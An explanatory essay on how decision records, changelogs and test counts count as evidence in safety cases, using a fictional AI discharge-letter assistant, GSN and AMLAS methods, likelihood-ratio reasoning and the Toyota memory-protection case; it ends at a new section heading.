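# Engineering Decision Records as Evidence for AI Safety Assurance

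## Decision records, changelogs, test counts and safety cases

Software teams record why they chose one design over another, what changed in each version, and how many tests passed. Safety assurance has a different purpose, which is to give people outside the team good reason to believe that a system is safe enough to use. When someone asks the developers of an AI system for evidence of safety, these ordinary engineering records are often what they have available. A reviewer must then judge what the records prove about safety.

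Suppose the folder comes from a fictional company that sells an AI assistant for hospital doctors. When a patient is about to go home, a language model reads the hospital notes and drafts the discharge summary, a letter to the patient's family doctor that lists the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines to continue. A hospital doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. If the letter still omits an allergy or gives the wrong dose, the family doctor may rely on it when prescribing and harm the patient. The folder holds 40 decision records, a changelog of 212 entries and a report that 12,000 tests passed.

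EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reported that NHS England, which leads the English health service, had a product of this kind live at two London hospital trusts in spring 2026. Doctors' organisations had asked for more evidence of its safety before other hospitals adopted it, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The minutes of NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) show that members had already raised the risk that a draft might lose clinically relevant information.

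### Decision records

A decision record is a short dated note of one design decision, giving its context, the options, the choice and the expected consequences. Programmers usually call it an architecture decision record, or ADR. Teams kept decision logs before the name existed, but Michael Nygard coined it, as *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) recounts, and his layout is still the usual starting point. He set it out in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a blog post that itself takes the form of a decision record. The layout has five parts:

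- Title: a short noun phrase, with a number that the team never reuses.
- Status: "proposed" while people are still discussing the decision, "accepted" once they agree, and "deprecated" or "superseded" if a later record changes or reverses it.
- Context: the technical, political and social pressures on the decision, in neutral language.
- Decision: what the team will do, in full sentences that begin "We will".
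- Consequences: everything the team expects to follow, including the bad parts.

Nygard wanted the whole thing to fit on a page or two and to sit in the same repository as the code. His layout has no separate place for the options that the team turned down. *Architecture Decision Record* recommends listing the serious ones with their pros and cons, and adding how confident the team was. One of the discharge assistant's 40 records might read like this:

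> **17. Medication list from the prescribing system**
>
> *Status:* Accepted, 3 March 2026.
>
> *Context:* In trial drafts the language model sometimes dropped a medicine or changed a dose. The hospital's prescribing system holds the list that the ward doctor approved. Doctors want a single letter without an attachment. We considered letting the model write the list and having a second model check it.
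>
> *Decision:* We will copy the list from the prescribing system into a fixed block of the letter. The language model will write the rest and will not edit the block.
>
> *Consequences:* Doses in the block will match the prescribing system. Any mistake in that system will be copied into the letter. The model may still mention medicines in its own text, which could contradict the block.

Nygard was thinking of a programmer who joins a project late and finds a decision that makes no sense to her. Without knowing the reasons for it, she can only keep it or reverse it blindly, and either may do damage. He wanted each record to read "as if it is a conversation with a future developer". Later users of the format write for roughly the same reader. The stated aim of python-project-template's *ADR-001* (2025), a real record from a small software project, is to share reasons with future developers,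 human or AI.

Researchers also judge decision record templates by how well they serve their users. In *One Size Fits All?*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) screened five templates and gave the best two to 33 software engineering students. Nygard's template did better than MADR, which is more detailed. The criteria were whether people could find the main fields, how quickly and easily they could write a record, and whether they would recommend the template. The study did not check whether the records described the software accurately, and a comparison of templates did not need to.

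So these writers were addressing colleagues rather than a regulator, which probably both helps and hinders a reviewer. In Record 17 they admit that errors in the prescribing system will pass into the letter, which a document written to win approval might have left out. But colleagues don't write down what they all know, and an outside reviewer may need that information.

Teams also don't record everything they decide. Nygard limited records to decisions that affect a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques or general qualities such as speed and security. The policy in Dev Leader's *Architecture decisions*, from another working project, excludes routine implementation choices and direct bug fixes. But a choice that is routine to a programmer can have serious consequences for a patient. For example, a single number in a settings file could determine how many days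 of hospital notes the model reads before it drafts the letter, and the team might not think that number worth recording.

A team should not rewrite a decision record once it has accepted it. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and links the two, so a well-kept file contains decisions that no longer hold. Many teams stop writing records early. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a survey of more than 900 GitHub repositories in which about half held fewer than five records, so a file of 40 is long. The person named on a record may not have written it. Architects in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reported using AI to generate decision records, while insisting that the judgement behind the reasons stay human.

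### Changelogs and test counts

A changelog lists what changed from one version of a system to the next. Keep a Changelog, a widely copied convention, has six headings: added, changed, deprecated (due for removal), removed, fixed and security. An entry for the discharge assistant might read "Fixed: the letter no longer repeats an allergy that appears twice in the notes."

Under that convention, a changelog lists only the changes that somebody thought users would want to know about, while version control software stores every edit to the code. The 212 entries in the folder are therefore the changes that someone considered notable, out of an unknown total. Keep a Changelog warns that a list with only some of the notable changes can mislead as much as having no list, because readers assume it is complete. It also allows language models to draft the entries, provided that a person decides what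 goes in.

Regulators usually call their form of changelog a version history, and they ask for more in it than a programmer's changelog needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. In its guidance on software documentation, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the FDA asks for a table of the versions that the maker tested, with dates and a brief description of all changes since the previous tested version. The last line should be the released version, with any differences between it and the tested version and an assessment of how those differences affect safety and effectiveness.

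A test count is a reported number of tests run or passed, with or without a description of what they tested. In a software test, someone chooses an input and an expected result, runs the program, and compares the output with that result. One test of the discharge assistant might check that the letter has a date, and another might check that every allergy in the notes appears in the letter, and each would add one to the count.

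The FDA asks for test details as well as totals. For tests of the whole system, it asks for the expected results, the observed results and an objective pass/fail decision. The test summary should identify the version tested, and the maker should report any changes it made after a test failed. A figure of 12,000 passes gives only the number of pass decisions and omits the other details.

### Safety cases, audits and regulators' reviews

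A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of claims, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the medication block in a signed letter matches the prescribing system". Evidence for that claim could be a comparison of finished letters with the prescribing system. In the argument, the developer explains why those letters resemble the ones hospitals will send and why the comparison would have caught a wrong dose.

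People writing safety cases tend to skip the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case template for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The template rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A folder of engineering records lacks the claim as well as the argument, but the records can still be used as evidence in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for military projects, accepts factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information as evidence. Decision records, changelogs and test results would each fit at least one of those categories.

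*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators would now set the goals, and companies, which knew their own plants best, would work out how to meet them and argue that they had. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that critics have a point about the lack of robust evidence that they work. They also accept that a safety case can become a paper exercise, a danger raised in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

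An audit uses criteria set by someone else. The standard definition, reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, is an independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The auditors may be outsiders, or company staff who are not responsible for what they examine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors should check AI companies' claims as well as their practices, with access to confidential material such as training processes and staff interviews. They think auditing can add to regulation but cannot replace it. A regulator's review, unlike an audit on its own, ends in a legal decision.

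| | Who asks | Who answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Whoever must accept the risk: a regulator, a customer or the developer's own management | The developer or operator, who writes the argument | Acceptance, rejection or limits on use; the developer revises the case as the system changes |
| Audit | An auditor, working from set criteria | The organisation under audit, which opens its records, systems and staff to questions | A report on how far the organisation meets the criteria |
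| Regulator's review | A public authority with legal powers | The company that wants to put the system on the market | Permission, refusal or a request for more information |

One product can face more than one of these. DCB0129, an English standard for health software, requires the maker to keep clinical safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital may, according to NHS guidance, demand the maker's safety case report, and must then assess the risks of using the product on its own wards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* is now re-examining these rules, and every focus group it consulted identified AI governance as one of the gaps.

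Whether a medical device regulator looks at a product depends on what the product is for. The NHS discharge tool counts as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class. But NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* reports British guidance that some tools that transcribe and summarise consultations, or draft letters for a clinician to check, are not medical devices. A drafting assistant could therefore be classified either way.

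### Intent, artefact and behaviour

A record can bear on three layers of the system. Design intent is what the developers meant the system to be or do. The artefact is what they built or ran: source code, a training configuration, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a log. Behaviour is what the system does when people use it. Assurance engineers make a related distinction between process evidence, about how a team developed a system, and product evidence, about the system itself.

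Record 17 shows how intention, artefact and behaviour can differ. The team intended that the language model would never edit the medication block. The artefact is the code that assembles the letter, and a programmer could have written it to send the whole letter back through the model for a final edit. Even if the code matches the team's decision, the behaviour could still be bad. For example, if a ward doctor changes a prescription after the assistant drafts the letter and nobody refreshes the block, the letter goes out with the old dose. Engineers also cannot yet reliably predict from a language model's weights what it will write about a particular patient, so they have to run it and check the output.

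A decision record is direct evidence of intent only. In Nygard's format, the status label "accepted" means that the people involved agreed to the decision, and none of the labels means that the decision was carried out. Some teams add a field for checking. Dev Leader's policy, for instance, calls for each record to explain how someone could check that the decision is still valid or that the project complies with it. This is useful, but it is also only evidence of intent until someone does the check. The Ministry of Defence asks for more from a safety case, namely evidence that the safety requirements match the system "as designed and implemented".

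The folder's other contents relate to other layers. A changelog concerns the artefact indirectly, because it is a person's description of an edit that version control records exactly. A passed test is evidence of behaviour for the version and input tested.

Intent still matters. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step among many. If they are right, a reviewer who ignored the decision records would miss much of what makes a system safe or unsafe. But decisions protect the patient only once someone has carried them out, and a reviewer learns from the record what to look for. With record 17, she can ask for the code that fills the medication block and search finished letters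 for medicines that appear in the model's own text but not in the block.

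## Deciding which safety claim a record supports, and how strongly

A reviewer reading Record 17 must first decide which claim it bears on, and then how much it should change her confidence in that claim. The order matters because a record can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another.

### Finding the record's place in the argument

Safety engineers often draw an argument as a diagram, so that readers can see what is supposed to support what. Many of them use Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation. A GSN diagram has six main elements:

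| Element | What the writer puts there | Example for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The medication block in a signed letter matches the prescribing system |
| Strategy | How smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue separately about the block and about the model's own text |
| Solution | A pointer to evidence | A comparison of 2,000 signed letters with the prescribing system |
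| Context | Information that fixes what the claim is about | A description of the block and of the wards that use the assistant |
| Assumption | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported | The prescribing system holds the list that the ward doctor approved |
| Justification | The reason for choosing or wording a claim or strategy | Why a separate argument about the block makes sense |

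Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and leads from a claim down to smaller claims and finally to solutions. A hollow arrowhead means "in context of" and attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications at the side. A reader looking for reasons to believe a claim has to follow the solid arrows, because the elements at the side only record what the claim covers, what its writer assumed and why the writer framed it that way.

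Most of Record 17 belongs at the side of the claim, as context, an assumption or a justification. The team's decision to use a fixed block that the language model does not edit explains what "medication block" means, so it is context. The remark that the prescribing system holds the doctor's approved list is a risky assumption. In GSN an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the claim, so if the hospital's list is out of date, that whole argument is in doubt. The team's reasons for copying the list instead of having a second model check the first are a justification for treating the block separately. The last consequence in the record, that the model may mention medicines in its own text, supports no claim and gives the safety case writer another one to prove.

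Drawing a solid arrow from "the medication block matches the prescribing system" straight to "Record 17" would be a mistake. SCSC describes almost the same mistake at an industrial plant, where somebody claims that the plant meets a requirement for defence in depth (several layers of protection, in case one fails) and cites "Plant design" as the solution. Readers can't see how the design shows that the requirement is met, so SCSC recommends putting smaller claims in between. For the discharge assistant, these might be that the code copies the list without passing it through the model, and that the block stays up to date until a doctor signs. Once the writer spells these out, it is obvious that Record 17 proves neither.

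SCSC also counts it as an error to move the record to a context element while still relying on it as proof. Its example is a fault tree (an analysis of how component failures combine to cause an accident) filed as context for a claimed failure rate. Information needed to show that a claim is true is evidence, and reviewers should be able to find and examine it as evidence.

A decision record can be a valid solution when the claim is about the decision. SCSC shows how one document can support two very different claims. The conclusions of a fault tree analysis support a claim about how often a hazard will occur, while its introduction supports a claim that the analysts followed a company standard. Record 17 similarly supports the claim that by March 2026 the team knew the model sometimes changed doses and had considered two remedies. That claim may well belong in a safety case, but some way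 below the top-level claim.

The fictional company has a folder but no argument, which SCSC calls "evidence without argument". SCSC gives a method for working upwards from the available evidence, but recommends it only to people who already have experience with GSN. The writer states what each item shows as a narrow claim, then looks for a higher claim that several narrow ones would support. At every level, she checks whether the level below gives enough support. Finally, she connects the result to a top claim that the safety case needs anyway.

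Record 17 supports only the narrowest claim, that the team decided on 3 March 2026 to copy the medication list. To claim that the software copies the list, the writer needs the code. SCSC says that nobody should press the writer to make evidence fit a claim it does not directly relate to. If the better evidence never arrives, she has to weaken the claim and any claims higher in the diagram that depend on it.

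### Separating safety from confidence

Even if decision records rarely support a safety claim directly, a safety case still needs a place for them. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed one in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They complained that writers included anything that might bear on safety, often "just in case", so the arguments rambled and reviewers could easily overlook their weaknesses.

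One proposal is to write two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. An example is the claim that the assistant's code does not change the medication block. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument, such as the claim that competent people reviewed that code.

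Assurance claim points join the two. On a GSN diagram they are small black squares, each marking a step that a sceptic could question and that therefore needs its own confidence argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues put them in three places:

- where smaller claims support a larger one, and the sceptic could ask whether they are enough
- where a context or assumption attaches to the argument, and she could ask whether it is accurate and fits this system
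- where evidence supports a claim, and she could ask whether the evidence is trustworthy and the right kind for this claim.

At each assurance claim point, the writer gives grounds for believing that step of the argument, identifies what is still unknown, and explains why the remaining gaps are tolerable. A gap might be tolerable because the missing information is unlikely to be bad, or because the rest of the argument would still hold if it were. The 2021 GSN standard includes assurance claim points. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* adds operational claim points, which connect a design-time argument to a separate argument about how people run the system. For the discharge assistant, the operational argument might cover what ward staff do when a prescription changes after the assistant has drafted the letter.

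Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues apply this scheme to a hypothetical insulin pump. The pump's design documentation appears as context for the top claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. This context has its own claim point, because the safety argument may not be valid if the documentation does not faithfully represent the pump. They then look for ways the documentation could mislead: the word processor might have corrupted the file, the writer might have cited the wrong version, or a patient might have altered the pump.

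They respond to the word processor worry by saying that nobody has reported such faults, and that engineers will test and analyse the pump as built, which would reveal an error in the document. So the reader trusts the document because of what engineers observe in the pump, and a company would be reasoning backwards if it offered the document as its reason for trusting the pump.

Record 17 needs a claim point for similar reasons. The team may have since replaced the decision, or the programmers may have built something else. If the only document in the folder that addresses either possibility is another decision record, the confidence argument still lacks the evidence it needs.

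### A good process and a safe product

Much of the confidence argument consists of process evidence. Software assurance has long relied on it, sometimes in place of product evidence, because testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as some industries need. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate of about one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The most critical aircraft software needs to fail less than once in a billion flying hours. They cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that demonstrating such a rate would take 114,155 years of testing.

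Safety standards specify how developers should work. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and DO-178B, for aircraft software, call for a more rigorous process when failure would do more harm. The car standard ISO 26262 also relies partly on process evidence. Developers argue that the software is good enough because the team followed the process.

Habli and colleagues call the distance between those two statements a "large inductive gap". In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, and here it is hard to tell how probable the conclusion is. They quote Felix Redmill, who pointed out that the recommended processes rest on value judgements and that developers can follow them carefully without reaching the required level of safety. They also quote John McDermid's conclusion that the evidence did not support the assumption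 that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid did not consider his assessment conclusive. Still, a regulator who accepts process evidence alone relies on a connection that the standards assume without demonstrating.

To narrow the gap, Habli and colleagues want an explicit argument about the product. Their example is the software that prevents an air-to-air missile from launching too early. The designers used two different components to handle the safety interlocks, so that a fault in one should not be enough to cause a launch. A team would put this sort of choice in a decision record, and it matters a great deal to safety. But having two components only helps if they are different enough not to fail together and if each does its job. The argument has to support those claims separately. For these components, Habli and colleagues use black-box testing (running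 the software without looking inside) and a mathematical analysis of the software's states.

The same paper offers the best defence of process evidence. Product evidence depends on people who choose the tests, run them and record the results, and a reviewer who knows nothing about how they did this has little reason to believe the results. Habli and colleagues would ask whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether they generated and ran the tests systematically, and whether they could trace each safety requirement to its tests. Even a mathematical proof needs this kind of backing, because people make mistakes in proofs too. They propose attaching a process argument to each item of product evidence, and demanding more rigour where the safety claim relies more heavily on that item.

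This seems right, and it means decision records are useful when there is other evidence for them to strengthen or weaken. Suppose the discharge company compares 2,000 letters with the prescribing system and finds no mismatches. That comparison is much weaker evidence if a decision record shows that the team left out patients whose prescriptions changed on the last day, and stronger if the record shows that they deliberately included extra patients of that kind.

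Aircraft makers rely on process evidence because nobody can test for 114,155 years. That reason is also weaker here, because a hospital produces discharge letters every day, and checking a few thousand medication blocks against the prescribing system is ordinary work. A company that offers only process evidence for a claim like this should expect the reviewer to ask why it didn't check the letters themselves.

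### Two logs in the York method for machine learning

Machine learning developers make many of the important decisions while collecting data and training the model. These decisions are easy to lose because they may never appear in the program's structure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) made a record of them part of the safety case. AMLAS, another York method, has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a GSN pattern, an argument template that developers fill in with details of their own system.

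The Data Generation Log covers the decisions developers make when collecting, preprocessing and augmenting data. In it, they must explain how the resulting data sets meet their requirements. If they used data from a similar system, they should say so and explain why the data is still valid. They should also give their reasons for reusing an existing data set and for how they handled missing data. In one medical example, many records lack the patient's blood pressure, so the developers estimate it from age after finding that the two are correlated in their data. Developers who add artificial examples, such as pictures with simulated lighting, should justify the claim that the simulation is close enough to reality.

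The Model Development Log covers training. In it, developers must document and justify all key decisions, including the model type and software tools, and describe how those choices affect the model's performance or robustness. A typical entry might explain that the team set a threshold at a certain value to keep false alarms below a set limit.

AMLAS treats the two logs differently. The Data Generation Log is context for the claim that the data meets its requirements. The solutions under that claim are validation results, which show whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The Model Development Log is a solution, but only for claims that the model type, parameters and development process were appropriate. For the claim that the chosen model meets the safety requirements on the team's internal test data, the solution is the test results.

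| | Data Generation Log | Model Development Log |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must record | Decisions about collecting, preprocessing and augmenting data, and how the data meets its requirements | Key decisions in training, with reasons and effects on performance or robustness |
| Argument it feeds | The argument that the data is sufficient | The argument that the team developed the model in a sufficient way |
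| Role in GSN | Context | Solution, for claims about the choice of model, its parameters and the process |
| What supports the neighbouring product claim | Data validation results | Internal test results |

The data argument and the training argument join the main safety argument at assurance claim points, beside the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements. Verification supports that claim, using data the developers have not seen. So even in a method that requires developers to log their decisions, the logs help a reviewer trust the test results but do not replace them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues also require a verification log, in which the testers record how they kept the verification data from the developers.

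Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply AMLAS to a system that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. One safety requirement is to correctly detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. The developers choose a widely used object detector, YOLO, and record its known benefits and problems in the log. They might also start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar things on the road.

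That is a sensible reason, and it supports the claim that the starting point was appropriate, but it does not show whether the finished system detects 95% of stop signs. The reason might even be wrong if a truck's camera sits much higher than a car's. The log is valuable because a reviewer can use it to request tests on signs that look different from the two heights.

The discharge assistant fits AMLAS less well. Paterson and colleagues mainly address traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than generative systems such as large language models. A small company is also likely to buy its language model from a supplier. It could keep both logs for its own adjustments and still know very little about the original training, where many of the decisions that affect a discharge letter were made.

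In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address newer systems, including generative models and AI agents. They point out that a supplier may update a model without the system owner's control, so the owner can no longer assume that it assessed the version in use. Their framework sorts safety case evidence into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. It also sorts claims into three types and arguments into five. The categories overlap on purpose, and one item can belong to several, because Lee and colleagues intend them as different ways of looking at a safety case.

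None of the seven families is specifically for design records. Record 17 would probably count as expert-driven evidence, since it reports what experts judged to be the best choice. A comparison of test letters with the prescribing system would be empirical evidence, and the same comparison on letters from a working ward would also be field data. The labels could help a reviewer notice that a safety case rests entirely on one kind of evidence. They don't indicate how strong any item is, since an expert's judgement can be excellent or worthless.

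### Working out how much a record should count

The methods so far match evidence to claims without measuring how strongly it supports them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a stricter approach to safety cases called Assurance 2.0. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assesses confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, critical examination of the argument, and the risks that remain. They use probability to judge whether evidence supports a claim. The evidence must both agree with the claim and discriminate between the claim and its denial strongly enough to pass a threshold.

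The simplest way to measure this is the likelihood ratio. The reviewer estimates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and divides by how probable it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

To update her belief, she multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, because she was equally likely to see the evidence whether the claim was true or false.

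Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures, which philosophers designed to express how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez list eight. Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed one of them in 1952:

[P(evidence | claim true) − P(evidence | claim false)] ÷ [P(evidence | claim true) + P(evidence | claim false)]

This measure runs from −1, when the evidence rules the claim out, through 0, when it makes no difference, to 1, when it establishes the claim. It ranks evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Neither depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand, which is useful when the company and the regulator start from different opinions.

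A reviewer might start at even odds on the claim that the medication block in a signed letter matches the prescribing system. She judges that a team like this one would have written Record 17 in 95% of cases if the claim were true, and in 80% of cases if it were false. Among 200 such companies, half with a true claim and half with a false one, 95 of the first group and 80 of the second would have the record. The claim would therefore be true for 95 of the 175 companies with the record, or 54%, so the record raises her confidence in the claim by about four percentage points.

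Now she checks an artefact, the code that assembles the letters. She runs it on a set of test patients and compares the medication blocks with the prescribing system. She judges that the check would pass 98% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Of the 200 companies, 98 pass with a true claim and 5 with a false one, so the claim is true for 98 of the 103 that pass, or 95%.

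| What the reviewer finds | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny–Oppenheim measure | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 17 is in the folder | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.09 | 54% |
| The folder has no such record | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | −0.60 | 20% |
| The artefact check passes | 98% | 5% | 19.6 | 0.90 | 95% |
| The artefact check fails | 2% | 95% | 0.02 | −0.96 | 2% |

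The record is weak because of the 80%. The reviewer estimates such a figure by thinking of ways the claim could be false. The code might send the finished letter back through the model, a dose might change after the draft, or the team might have run out of time to build the fixed block. In each case the folder would still contain Record 17, unchanged. The artefact check would catch most of these problems, though it could miss a late change of dose if none of the test patients had one.

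On the figures in the table, a missing record should worry the reviewer far more than an existing one should reassure her. If careful teams nearly always write such a record, its absence suggests that the team was not careful. But if the team stopped writing records early, as many do, she can infer very little from a missing one.

All these percentages are judgements, and it is fair to object that the calculation makes guesswork look exact. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues kept their confidence arguments in words and left the numbers to anyone who found them useful. A reviewer can partly answer the objection by varying her guesses. If only 60% of companies with a false claim would have the record, the record raises her confidence from 50% to 61%, which is still a modest change. If the check would wrongly pass 20% of the time, it raises her confidence to 83%, so it still counts for much more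 than the record. Her estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false deserves the most thought. Confirmation bias, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) counts among the weaknesses of current practice, could distort that estimate most.

A reviewer's confidence after a check also depends on their confidence before it. A reviewer who initially thought the claim 10% likely would think it 69% likely after a successful check, and might reasonably want another check.

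The calculation also shows why she had to decide which claim the record supports before judging how strongly it supports it. Suppose the claim is instead that the team knew by March 2026 that the model sometimes changed doses. If that were true, the record would be about as likely as before, say 95%. If it were false, the record could hardly exist unless somebody wrote it later, so she might put its probability at 2%. The likelihood ratio is now nearly 48, and the same record raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to 98%.

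### Several records, and records that admit a problem

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many decision records can make a reviewer almost certain of a safety claim before anyone has looked at the software, so there must be an error in the reasoning. Suppose a company has 40 records and feels that together they must be worth something as evidence. If every record bore on the medication block and had a likelihood ratio of 1.19, multiplying the ratios would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 99.9%. Eighteen such records would be enough to count for more than the artefact check.

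Treating the records as independent is a mistake. After reading the first one, she has to ask how probable the second is given that the first exists. If the same architect wrote both from the same understanding of the system, the second was almost certain to exist whether or not the claim is true. She might put its probability at 99% if the claim is true and 98% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, which raises her belief from 54.3% to 54.5%. If the architect misunderstood how the letters are assembled, all 40 records could repeat the misunderstanding.

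SCSC also warns reviewers, without the arithmetic, that two forms of evidence are less convincing together if both start from the same flawed model of the system. The later *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a method for calculating confidence in a whole argument that treats claims differently depending on how independent and diverse they are. So a reviewer gains more from one item with a different source, such as a pharmacist's comparison of real letters, than from another ten records by the same team. The reviewer also gains from a record whose author had a reason to disagree, such as a clinical safety officer who opposed the design and then explained in writing what changed her mind.

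A record in which the team admits a problem can be much stronger evidence. In Record 17, the team admits that the model's own text could contradict the block. Suppose the reviewer starts out 50% confident that such contradictions are a real problem. Perhaps 40% of teams would write a sentence like that if they were, and only 4% if they were not, since few teams would bother to invent a problem. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises her confidence to 91%. She would have learned much less if the team had written that the model's text would never contradict the block, because teams write reassuring sentences both when they are right and when they are mistaken. She might estimate that 60% of teams would write that sentence if it were true and 45% if it were false, which would raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to only 57%.

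Courts reason similarly when they give special treatment to statements against the speaker's own interests, because people don't usually say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. An admission should count for more when the writer had more to lose, and a team that writes only for its colleagues may not have felt that it was risking much. Nygard's template also asks for bad consequences, so a team may fill the space with something harmless, such as "The hospital will need to keep the prescribing system running." An admission is more informative when it is specific, when it would be awkward to explain to a customer, and when nothing in the template prompted it.

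Reporting a problem can also make the rest of the record somewhat more believable, since an author who reports one is less likely to be hiding others. But the team in Record 17 wrote only that contradictions could happen, not how often they do or whether doctors notice them before signing. The reviewer will have to get that from the letters.

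## Checking that the system was built and trained as the record says

Record 17 had a low likelihood ratio because the folder would contain the same page whether or not anybody built the fixed medication block. Engineers sometimes describe a protection their system lacks or a practice they did not follow, and they may believe the description themselves. This happened with a Toyota car's engine computer, and more recently with the training of language models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

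### Toyota's error-correcting memory

In a 2005 Toyota Camry, sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the accelerator pedal, a computer works out how far to open the throttle (the valve that lets air into the engine), and a small motor moves it. No cable connects the pedal to the engine. After about 3,000 complaints that Toyotas had sped up on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's engineers answered in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

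Few outside reviewers get as much help as NASA's software team got from Toyota. The team reported unrestricted access to the design, drawings and source code. It worked on Toyota's premises from April to August 2010, met Toyota's engineers several times a day and sent them more than 100 requests, which staff in Japan worked on overnight. The team asked most of its questions several times to be sure it had understood the answers.

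NASA's engineers wrote that both processors in the engine computer had error detection and correction (EDAC), circuitry that repairs errors in memory. Memory stores data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and stray radiation or an electrical fault can flip one. EDAC stores a few extra bits with each item of data and uses them to correct one flipped bit or detect two. The engineers relied on it in NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C*, which names EDAC and second copies of data as the computer's protection against data corruption.

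The main processor's memory had no EDAC, according to Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified against Toyota in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash. He and three colleagues had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, Barr writes that NASA "was told" the memory had EDAC. Philip Koopman (2014), another software expert on the same side, writes more cautiously in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that NASA credited the memory with this protection "apparently because Toyota told NASA". He adds that Exponent, a consultancy that Toyota had hired, made the same claim in a public report. A reader who found the claim in both NASA's report and Exponent's might have thought that one confirmed the other, although both could have got it from Toyota.

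The engineers could miss this even with the source code because EDAC is part of the chip, not the program. NASA's software team mentioned in passing that Toyota treated the exact details of the processor as a trade secret. So the engineers' access was less complete than it sounds, and asking Toyota the same question several times could not make up for that.

The missing circuitry matters because memory errors are routine in a large fleet. Koopman roughly estimated that if people drove each of the 430,000 or so Camrys Toyota built in a year for an hour a day, a single chip in each car would produce about 31 dangerous hardware faults a year across the fleet, and the computer's fail-safes would catch only some of them. Barr argues that one flipped bit could stop one of the 24 tasks the software runs side by side. One of those tasks handles both the throttle command and all five of the fail-safe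 modes NASA described. In a vehicle test Barr presented, a task stopped while the cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Barr also found no second copy of the variable that holds the target throttle angle. He writes that NASA believed the software always kept copies. This is slightly unfair, because NASA's engineers wrote in Appendix C that only a subset of the data had them. But in the main report's summary, which more people read than the appendix, they wrote without that limit that copies protected the throttle control variables.

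### How full the stack was

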